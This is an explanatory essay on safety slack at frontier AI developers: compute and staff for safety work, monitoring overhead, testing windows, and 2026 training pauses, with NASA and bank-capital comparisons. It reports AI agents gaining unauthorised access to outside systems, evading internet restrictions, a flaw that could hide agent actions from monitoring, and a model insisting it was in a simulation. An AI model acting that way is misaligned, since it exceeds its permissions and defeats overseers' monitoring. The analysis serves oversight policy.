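A limit on hours works better alongside a minimum crew. A site with one running reactor must have four licensed operators on duty at all times, which takes 672 hours of work a week. If each operator can average at most 54 hours a week, the site needs at least 13 of them, before allowing for vacations, illness and training. The two rules together force the owner to hire, because under the hours limit alone it could leave jobs empty, and under the crew minimum alone it could make everyone work longer.

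Thirteen operators is only the minimum. If one quits, the other 12 would have to average 56 hours a week, which is over the limit. Training and licensing a replacement takes more than a year, so a plant that wants to avoid waivers during that time has to employ a fourteenth operator before anyone leaves.

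## Compute and staff for safety work at AI developers

Most of the slack in refineries, hospitals and airlines is in staffing. A frontier AI developer also depends on compute, the processing capacity for training, testing and running AI models. Testing a finished model for dangerous behavior can use the same chips as training a stronger one or answering customers' questions, so safety work competes with those activities for chip time as well as for staff.

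### What would count as slack

Suppose testers find that a new model has been hiding some of its actions. The developer would then need chips it can switch to the investigation that day and researchers who are not tied to the next launch. It would also need monitoring it can extend to more of the model's work until it knows how far the problem goes.

Reserving a fixed share of compute for safety does not guarantee slack. A developer might reserve 6,000 of its 100,000 chips for safety research and keep them all busy with studies it must finish before the next launch. If an investigation then needs 3,000 chips for two weeks, half of those studies stop. A rival with 4,000 safety chips, most of them running jobs that can wait, does less safety research in an ordinary week but has more slack.

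A developer can keep compute available for safety work without leaving chips idle. A large training run saves its progress at intervals, so the developer can stop it and resume later with little lost work. As in the earlier example of emergencies that interrupt ordinary jobs, a system can be almost fully used and still respond quickly, provided someone has the authority to interrupt the other work.

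That authority is harder to use when chips are scarce. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes the registration statement that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and internal use, and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. It can therefore reassign chips easily in principle, but nearly every reassignment takes them from someone who wants them. The company also warns that some of its infrastructure may not suit its needs if they change.

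Public accounts of how AI developers use their compute could show slack separately from safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes regular audited disclosures and gives an invented example in which 4 percent of compute goes to research that does not advance capabilities, 4 percent goes to safeguard classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous uses), and 7 percent is idle. In a second version of the example, a large amount of compute moves away from capability research, but the idle share stays at 7 percent. The idle share could overstate the slack, since some idle chips may be broken or waiting for data.

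### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026 Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its research compute. The company said it chose this measure because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Outsiders can check chip use more easily than how researchers spend their time.

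From July 13 to July 20, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. For the research and development that AI systems carried out, the share was about 12 percent.

The 6 percent is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. If research used two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, for example, safety research would have used about 4 percent of the total.

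Anthropic considers the figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the separate compute that runs the company's safety classifiers. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor measure of its overall effort. For example, a team that reads a model's answers for signs of deception may need many people but little compute.

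Deciding what counts as safety research is difficult. A better way to make a model follow instructions, for instance, could make it both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to track what improves capabilities. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as something else. Anthropic similarly leaves dual-purpose work out of its safety figure, which makes the safety share look smaller but also makes it harder to inflate.

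One week is a short sample, and safety research's share of compute can rise without any increase in the research itself. Suppose safety research uses 6 of the 100 units of compute not serving customers, and a training run using 40 of those units ends. If those 40 units go to customers, safety research's share rises to 6 out of 60, or 10 percent. Gan adds that the labels were best-effort and that Anthropic normally assesses its compute as a whole instead of by individual workload.

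Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the numbers as a snapshot. The company promises outside evaluators enough access to monitor the numbers, and expects them to change if developers coordinate on pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Repeated measurements would be more informative, especially if they also covered how much compute the safety teams asked for and how long they waited when they needed more, neither of which the snapshot includes.

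### The cost of monitoring

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. In August, it reported that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the added cost.

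How much of OpenAI's total compute the monitoring uses depends on how much work the system covers. If the covered work takes a tenth of the company's compute, the monitoring uses another 2 percent, rising to 10 percent if the covered work takes half.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | About 6% | About 20% |
| What the company counted | Safety research | A new monitoring system |
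| What the percentage is of | All compute for AI research and development | The compute cost of the work the system covers |
| What it leaves out | Safety classifiers and dual-purpose research | Safety research and all other safeguards |

The two percentages therefore cannot show which company does more for safety. A single developer could spend 6 percent of its research compute on safety studies and also accept a 20 percent overhead for monitoring its most dangerous experiments.

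An overhead of this kind has the advantage over a fixed budget that monitoring grows with the work. But once a developer decides that some work is too dangerous to run unmonitored, the 20 percent becomes part of the minimum for that work. Slack is then whatever additional capacity would let the developer monitor more closely after an alarm. If a developer had 120 units of compute, with 100 doing the work and 20 monitoring it, doubling the overhead to 40 percent without adding chips would require cutting the work by about 14 percent.

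Adding human reviewers is harder than adding chips. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August 2026, and that an automatic system had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a person.

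If each of those 50 transcripts takes an hour to read, reading them all requires little more than one full-time reviewer. Reading 1 percent of the flagged transcripts would require 25 reviewers. Anthropic may be right that the rest do not need human review, since automated checks can dismiss many false alarms. But if those checks begin to miss something, the company would need many more reviewers who understand its systems, and it could not hire them in a week.

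### Taking compute from customers or from research

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used a mathematical model to study where AI developers should get extra compute for safety work. In the model, no chips sit idle, so a developer that wants more compute for safety must take it from customers or from capability research, which trains stronger AI models.

The scenario covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming the top human experts. At the start, 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months. The catastrophe in this scenario is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

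Some of the danger builds up for as long as a model of a given capability is in use. The rest comes from each step to a more capable one. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both:

monthly risk = (risk from current models + risk per step × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

How fast that knowledge grows depends on the share of compute that safety research receives:

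relative speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

The first half represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer discovers by watching its models in use. The second half has diminishing returns. Nearly tripling the safety share, from 5 to 14.8 percent, speeds up learning by only 36 percent. The difference accumulates, and by the end of 18 months the monthly risk is about 43 percent lower than it would have been with a 5 percent share.

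Gan caps customers' losses at 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the period, or about two months of average service. In the model, the last chips customers receive are worth less to them than the first, so cutting their compute by 22 percent reduces the value they receive by 11.5 percent. The table shows the effect of this cut when capability research keeps its 50 percent.

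| Plan | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| One switch, 30% of the way to the final capability | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third, falling to 5% by the halfway point | The rest | 51% |

All three alternatives reduce the total value to customers by the same amount. The front-loaded plans do better because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk. Giving up service early also sacrifices less value, since the developer has fewer chips and weaker models then.

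### What the 51 percent depends on

The fall from 75 to 51 percent comes from a model whose inputs Gan chose to match certain judgments, and nobody has measured either number. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, the risk is 40 percent if developers must first make a convincing case that their systems are safe. Gan modeled that requirement as a 12-month pause at the start.

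To match those two judgments, a month of safety research at the original 5 percent share has to reduce all later risk by about 8 percent, and a year of it by nearly two-thirds, which assumes a very productive research field. If real safety research produces less per month, or if its results stop applying to stronger models, the extra compute will reduce risk by less.

If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the front-loaded plan reduces it to 14 percent. The plan cuts cumulative risk by about half in both cases, so this part of the result holds under either forecast. However, it assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the final capability level. When Gan let the danger continue after that, a plan with a constant safety share left the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent.

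Whether to take safety compute from customers or from capability research also depends on the assumptions. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability level, but it also exposes people to each level's risks for longer. On balance, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research reduces risk by 25 percent more than one taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better AI models and for the chips that become available when the research is finished. Because progress in the analysis's model depends on the square root of research compute, a developer that halved its research share would finish after 22 months instead of 18.

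If customers can use all the released chips at once, they lose a lot by waiting, and taking safety compute from them during the 18 months causes a smaller loss. If they can use none, capability research should contribute too. The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute instead of 50. At Anthropic, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went elsewhere. From these figures, Gan concludes that the extra safety compute should come from capability research. However, the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

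The model also leaves out surprises, because it assumes that knowledge accumulates smoothly and that the regulator who sets the shares knows in advance how the danger will develop. That is why the best plan can return safety research to 5 percent at the halfway point, even though three-quarters of the original risk lies in the second half. A real developer might discover a new kind of failure late in the period, when that plan gives safety teams their smallest share. It could still temporarily move chips from serving customers to safety work, but only if it had kept the authority and staff to do so. Gan's result supports doing more safety research early, but the model doesn't account for the value of being able to respond later.

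### Staff who are free to investigate

Compute is of little use in an investigation without people who know what to test. The number of these people who could leave their current work for a month matters most at AI developers, as it did at Peninsula Haven and Texas City. Total headcount doesn't show this, though a sharp fall in headcount is still a bad sign.

In the best-known example, OpenAI created a team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in an interview with Fortune that the number of people working on the long-term safety of advanced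 AI at the company had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

Kokotajlo made his estimate from outside OpenAI, after leaving over safety concerns, and both examples are too old to show how the company staffs safety work now. Dissolving a team also does not necessarily end its work, because its members can continue it in other groups. Safety researchers who work beside product engineers may hear about problems sooner. But they may also answer to a manager with a launch date, and then they are no longer free to investigate a problem when doing so would delay the launch.

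In late 2026, Anthropic moved researchers from capability work to safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's voluntary steps toward the safety laws that Amodei, its chief executive, is proposing. A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) summarizes one step as moving "a significant number of researchers" to safety, but gives no figure, so the size of the move is unclear.

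The move suggests that capability researchers can serve as a reserve for safety work. They already know how the company trains its models, so they probably need less preparation than a reactor operator, who takes a year or more to train and license. Anthropic moved them while it was delaying the training of its next model, when some of them may have had less to do. If they go back once training starts, the spare capacity will have come from the delay and ended with it. If they stay and their new managers fill their weeks with planned studies, safety research will gain workers but no spare capacity.

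### AI researchers as spare labor

AI agents could remove a long-standing limit on slack, the time it takes to add skilled workers, because spare compute could serve as spare labor as well as spare equipment. A refinery with extra money still needs time to hire or train experienced operators, but a developer with idle chips can start hundreds of agents in an afternoon.

IT之家 reports that in August 2026 Claude was leading about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, though it did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the ratings, so the percentages depend partly on the model's judgment of its own role.

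The figures cover research and development as a whole, so they do not show how good agents are at safety research. According to IT之家, an AI that leads a task on the scale Anthropic used can do most of it from a high-level instruction, but a person still supervises.

Agents could probably help more in an investigation when people understand the problem well. When researchers can measure a failure, agents can try many remedies and keep whatever improves the score. A developer could use them this way to clear a backlog of known problems before a launch. At the start of an emergency, though, there may be no score, because people are still working out what has gone wrong and whether it matters.

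Even a rising score can mislead, because a remedy may teach a model to pass the test without removing the underlying fault.

People may therefore have to decide which of the agents' results to trust, and the queue formula shows how delays grow as these reviewers near capacity. Suppose one expert needs half a day to check each result, and so can check 10 a week. If agents produce eight a week, each result waits about two working days on average before the expert starts on it. If they produce 9.5, the wait is nearly two weeks. If more agents push output above 10, the backlog keeps growing. Better automatic tests would help by rejecting weak results before they reach the expert. Agents would also help if they explained their evidence in a form that is quick to check.

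This reserve also has a weakness that human staff do not share, because hundreds of agents running on the same model all have that model's blind spots. A developer that suspected its newest model of deception would have good reason to stop using that model for safety research, and would lose the extra labor when it needed it most. An older model that it trusts could do some of the work, but the rest would depend on how many human researchers the developer had kept free.

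## Time pressure at well-funded AI developers

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company with that much cash can probably afford any safety work it wants to do. If the work still falls behind, the company is more likely to be short of compute, skilled people or time than of money.

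### A lead of a few months

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimated that they are also rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay uses almost half of that lead. A six-month delay for testing would put the company three months behind, unless the rival slowed down too.

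The faster a developer improves its models, the more progress it loses with each week of delay. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the fall of 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

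In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They wrote that no company could risk slowing down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground.

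This pressure gives developers a real incentive to move quickly, but they could still choose to slow down. A developer with $81 billion can survive finishing second, though it would lose customers and influence. Amodei also argues that staying in front helps safety because a leading company has more power to pull its rivals toward responsible practices. Developers are therefore short of time partly because they have chosen to keep up, much as BP cut the budget at Texas City in a year of record profit because it wanted the money for other purposes.

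### From six months to a few days

The testing window is the calendar time between a model being ready to test and people starting to use it. The best-known figures come from an April 2025 Financial Times report, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes. OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days with o3, a much more capable model. People involved in the work said that tests were less thorough, that resources were too few, and that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

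One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. A few days of testing would have missed those capabilities unless testers had since found quicker methods. METR, which also tested o3, cautioned at the time that it had tested the model for a relatively short period and with only simple agent software, so o3 could probably do better than the results showed.

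The contrast between six months and a few days may be exaggerated, because the six months covers all of GPT-4's testing, while the few days is only the time some testers had with o3. OpenAI's own staff may have had longer.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency claim is plausible for tests with fixed questions, since a program can put thousands of them to a model in an hour and grade the answers.

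Automation does not resolve two other complaints. OpenAI had promised to give models extra training to test how far someone could misuse them, but the Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also sometimes worked on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in training. A former employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

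Developers have published little about testing windows for their 2026 models, but OpenAI's Astra gives a rough idea of the pace. OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had launched the model by September 11, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). At most five weeks therefore passed between the warning and the launch. OpenAI had also tested Astra before August 7, so this was not the whole testing window, and it may have used the five weeks well. But five weeks is a short time to build and check new safeguards for a model that might be in the company's highest risk category.

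A window that ends with public release also leaves out internal deployment, a company's use of a new model for its own work. In the summer of 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during testing. Some safety work on such models has to be finished before testing starts, and some before training starts.

### Tests that cannot be hurried

A developer can finish some tests sooner by using more chips. If a model has to answer 10,000 questions, 100 copies can each answer 100 of them. A test of how an agent behaves over a long period can't be split up in the same way.

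Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent starts ignoring its limits during two weeks of continuous work. The developer could run 300 copies for one day each. If none misbehaved, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of agents misbehave on their first day. But the test would not show how agents behave on the tenth day, which takes ten days to observe however many chips the company owns.

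Simulation can save some of this time. In a simulated office, colleagues can answer the agent's emails instantly and a week of business can pass in an hour. But an agent may behave differently if it thinks its surroundings are fake. In one of the summer's incidents, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model kept to its initial belief that it was in a simulation even after it encountered evidence that it was on the live internet, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Some tests therefore need real conditions, where the agent has to wait for people to reply.

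When a model fails a test, someone also has to find the cause, retrain the model and test it again, in that order. If each round takes a week, there is time for two rounds in two weeks and 26 in six months. More staff could work on several faults at once, but nobody can start the second round on a fault until the first one ends.

Other tests depend on people outside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how experts tried their own biological scenarios on new models and scored how much help they got. When OpenAI released a model that anyone could download and modify, outside reviewers spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods for estimating the worst someone could do with the model, and their advice led to changes. They reviewed OpenAI's experiments instead of running their own because few organizations outside the major developers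 have the necessary equipment and expertise, so more time alone would not have let them run the tests themselves.

A long testing window, like reserved compute, contains slack only if planned work does not fill it. A developer with four weeks for testing and three weeks of planned tests could spend the extra week investigating an unexpected result and still launch on time.

### Long hours

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that some researchers and executives at leading AI companies were working 80 to 100 hours a week. A few months earlier, Wired had reported that OpenAI was largely closing for a week so that staff could recover, after many had worked about 80 hours a week. Both reports are more than a year old and rely on interviews and internal messages, so they do not show what is typical. They also do not separate safety staff from other employees.

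An 80-hour week is longer than the 72 hours that American nuclear plants normally allow their operators. Most AI researchers do not need to be as alert as a reactor operator, because they can usually correct a mistake the next morning. The greater problem, as in an understaffed plant, is that they have few spare hours for an emergency. An extra 20 hours of work would bring an 80-hour week to 100 hours, or more than 14 hours a day with no day off.

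Some safety jobs at AI developers have begun to resemble control-room work. Under OpenAI's new monitoring system, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default because a tired person does not have to prove that something is wrong. But people have to be available at all hours to make the decision, and if a company fills those shifts with researchers who already work long days, exhausted people will answer the alerts.

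### OpenAI stops twice

After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed its research projects one by one to decide which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. When OpenAI described these steps on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

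Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to test the new safeguards. OpenAI used the time to isolate risky work from the internet, attack its own defenses and monitor more of its models' activity. It said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

A significant number of projects involving Astra were also still waiting in August for engineers to move them to the more secure systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, so the pause had apparently interrupted some of the research it was meant to give more time to.

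Anthropic paused some training that summer too. After its models took unauthorized actions on outside systems during security tests, the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the actions to a failure of operational security and two flaws in the models' behavior. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety rules.

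OpenAI stopped again in late September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. This time it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI develops, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

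Training resumed on October 1, six days after that announcement. In the meantime, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organizations use. A pause of days was long enough to find real problems, though nobody knows how many the agents missed.

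### Amodei's case for pacing

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for pacing across the whole industry. One reason was that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the July incident at OpenAI. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

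People have called for a pause in AI development since 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models show such behavior, and researchers can study it. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

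Under the plan, developers would first give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could independently check the developers' practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has since begun working with some evaluators.

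Agreement between companies is harder, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of it would be legally difficult without government support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also discussed a joint voluntary pause at a company meeting that month, according to Siddiqui. But when reporters asked President Trump about AI in late September, he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

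Amodei explains why extra time is more useful now than in 2023, but does not establish how much is enough. At the rate assumed in Gan's model, six weeks of safety research would remove about 12 percent of later risk, but one company's delay would help less if its rivals kept going.

A coordinated slowdown would also benefit the companies already in the lead. Amodei says it would give developers time without sacrificing "commercial advantage", but a trailing company might see it as a way to keep them behind. This gives other companies and governments a reason to examine the terms closely, but it doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

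### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. It could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

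Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely from teams that build and run models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were making the same move. Since April, the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security.

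News outlets described the announcement differently. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Lotz mentions both paused launches and the delay to pretraining, so the company may have done both. Holding back a finished model gives testers more time, but starting pretraining six weeks late does so only if the company also moves the release date. If it kept the original date, testers could have less time than before.

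| | What stopped | What continued | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations | "Great cost and delays", with no figure |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Security improvements | Several weeks of that training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Attacks on its own defenses by AI agents | At least six days of training |
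| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | Alignment and security work | At least six weeks of a lead of a few months |

### Spare time or repair time

The pauses show that a developer can stop work and survive. Two rivals paused their most valuable work in the same summer without waiting for a treaty or a law. Investors did not punish Anthropic for its longer delay. Its shares opened about 7 percent higher on the day of the announcement and closed up 15.9 percent, at $106.45.

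But one day's share price is weak evidence that safety is good for business. Anthropic had been public for less than two weeks, and some investors may have bought shares because of rumors that weekend that it had found a way to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumors. Still, the rise makes it harder for executives to claim that shareholders would never tolerate a delay.

Three of the four interruptions followed an incident, so they were closer to emergency repairs than to planned slack. One commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer pauses and added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Anthropic's November delay is proactive, but the company has already assigned the six weeks to particular work, so they will contain slack only if Anthropic is prepared to extend them when something unexpected comes up.

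Critics doubt that such short, voluntary delays are enough. Six weeks is about 12 percent of the shorter period that Amodei asked for in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the summer pauses a good first step but told Fortune that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's obligations as a former nonprofit, says the company should answer for decisions including how quickly it resumed work after partial fixes.

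Outsiders also have few ways to check these delays. Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was confident enough to resume. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but as of October they had not verified the fixes.

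It is harder still to prove that a delay happened at all. A company might announce a six-week delay to a training run that was late anyway because its chips or data were not ready. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but a reader of the announcement could not rule it out. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could, if they saw the original schedule, records of what the chips were used for instead, and the safety work staff completed in those weeks. Fixed waiting periods would be easier to check because everyone would know their length in advance.

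### Which shortage matters most

A useful test is to imagine giving a developer more of one resource but no more of the others, and ask how much more safety work it could do within a few months.

| Extra resource | Signs of a shortage in 2026 | What it would add on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Few, after an $81 billion offering | Very little until the company could turn it into chips or staff |
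| Compute | OpenAI turned away new subscribers | More monitoring, larger experiments and more AI agents |
| Skilled people | Anthropic moved more than 200 employees or planned to | Faster repairs and more investigations |
| Calendar time | Rivals are a few months apart | Longer agent tests and more rounds of repair |

Extra money would help least at a company like Anthropic. It may help smaller developers and outside testing groups more, because they still have to find money for equipment and salaries that the largest companies can easily afford.

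Compute is in shorter supply. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had strained its capacity. It would not have turned those customers away if it could have quickly bought more chips. More compute would help safety teams only if managers did not give it to customers or capability research instead, and the companies' own figures suggest that safety research gets a small share.

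OpenAI's experience in August is the best evidence that people can be the main constraint. The company had already made time by stopping some of its training, yet projects were still waiting for engineers to move them to secure systems. Anthropic's transfers suggest the same. It could have paid almost any salary for new staff, but it took people from its own product and model-building teams, probably because they already knew its systems.

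Time is therefore scarcer than money, but extra time is not always enough. When a finished model needs long agent tests and several rounds of repair, extra weeks would help more than anything else. When developers are building the safeguards that should be in place before training starts, extra weeks help only if skilled people are free to do the work. Anthropic's November delay is promising because the company moved staff to safety work at the same time.

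A company also has less control over how much a delay hurts it than over its other resources. It can buy chips or transfer engineers whatever its rivals do, but a week of delay hurts it much more if a rival launches a better model that week than if the others are also waiting. A developer that has set aside six weeks for safety in November may therefore find them much harder to defend in December.

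## Ways to ring-fence safety margins

Ring-fencing means setting resources aside under rules that prevent their use for production. The rules must specify which resources they protect, who may release them and under what conditions. Minimum crew rules, for example, protect a set number of staff, and a regulator usually decides on exceptions. Other industries have ring-fenced engineers, money and time, and AI developers have begun to make similar promises about compute and testing.

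A reserve that nobody may use is useless. The economist Charles Goodhart describes a traveler who reaches a railway station late at night and is relieved to see one taxi. The driver refuses to take the traveler because a local rule requires at least one taxi to be at the station at all times.

### Engineers outside the shuttle program

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes NASA as "straining to do too much with too little". The board wanted to take technical decisions away from the managers responsible for schedule and cost. It recommended an independent engineering authority that would set technical requirements and have the sole power to waive them. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, so shuttle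 managers short of money could not cut its staff.

The board expected the accident to make people scrupulous for a while, but "that energy will inevitably dissipate over time". It therefore asked NASA to report to Congress on the reforms every year, as part of the budget review. NASA answered only to the White House and Congress, so the board held both responsible for enforcement.

NASA opened its Engineering and Safety Center the same year. The center has its own budget and investigates problems for any program that needs help, often with specialists borrowed from elsewhere in the agency. Its engineers serve as slack because no program manager can assign them to production. But the borrowed specialists have other jobs, so the center has less help when the rest of NASA is short of people.

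The independent authority changed sooner. NASA first gave it to senior engineers who answered to the chief engineer at headquarters. In 2006 NASA moved it to engineering managers at its field centers, who were still outside the programs' chain of command. That June, NASA's chief engineer and its top safety official both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, because more foam might break off the tank. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials did not appeal, and Discovery landed safely.

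The reform ensured that the objection reached the top, but the person at the top also had a schedule to keep. The shuttle's later record does not show whether the reforms worked. It flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but given two losses in its first 113 flights, the chance of that was about 68 percent even without reforms.

Staff cuts can weaken a technical authority without abolishing it. In 2025 nearly 4,000 NASA employees, about a fifth of the workforce, signed up to leave. That July, hundreds of current and former employees signed the Voyager Declaration, a public letter that objected to the cuts and to any changes to NASA's technical authority made for reasons other than safety.

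### Bank capital that may fall

Bank regulators have designed a reserve that banks are allowed to use. A bank's capital absorbs its losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank must hold high-quality capital worth at least 4.5 percent of its assets, weighted by risk. Above that minimum is a buffer of another 2.5 percent. A bank may draw on the buffer, but it must then keep more of its profits instead of paying them out as dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

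| Capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Share of profits the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| Above 7% | None |
| 6.375% to 7% | 40% |
| 5.75% to 6.375% | 60% |
| 5.125% to 5.75% | 80% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $7 billion of capital. If it loses $1 billion in a recession, its capital falls to 6 percent of risk-weighted assets. It can keep lending without asking permission, but it must retain 60 percent of its profits until it has rebuilt part of the buffer. This restriction penalizes shareholders and managers, who would otherwise be tempted to pay the money out.

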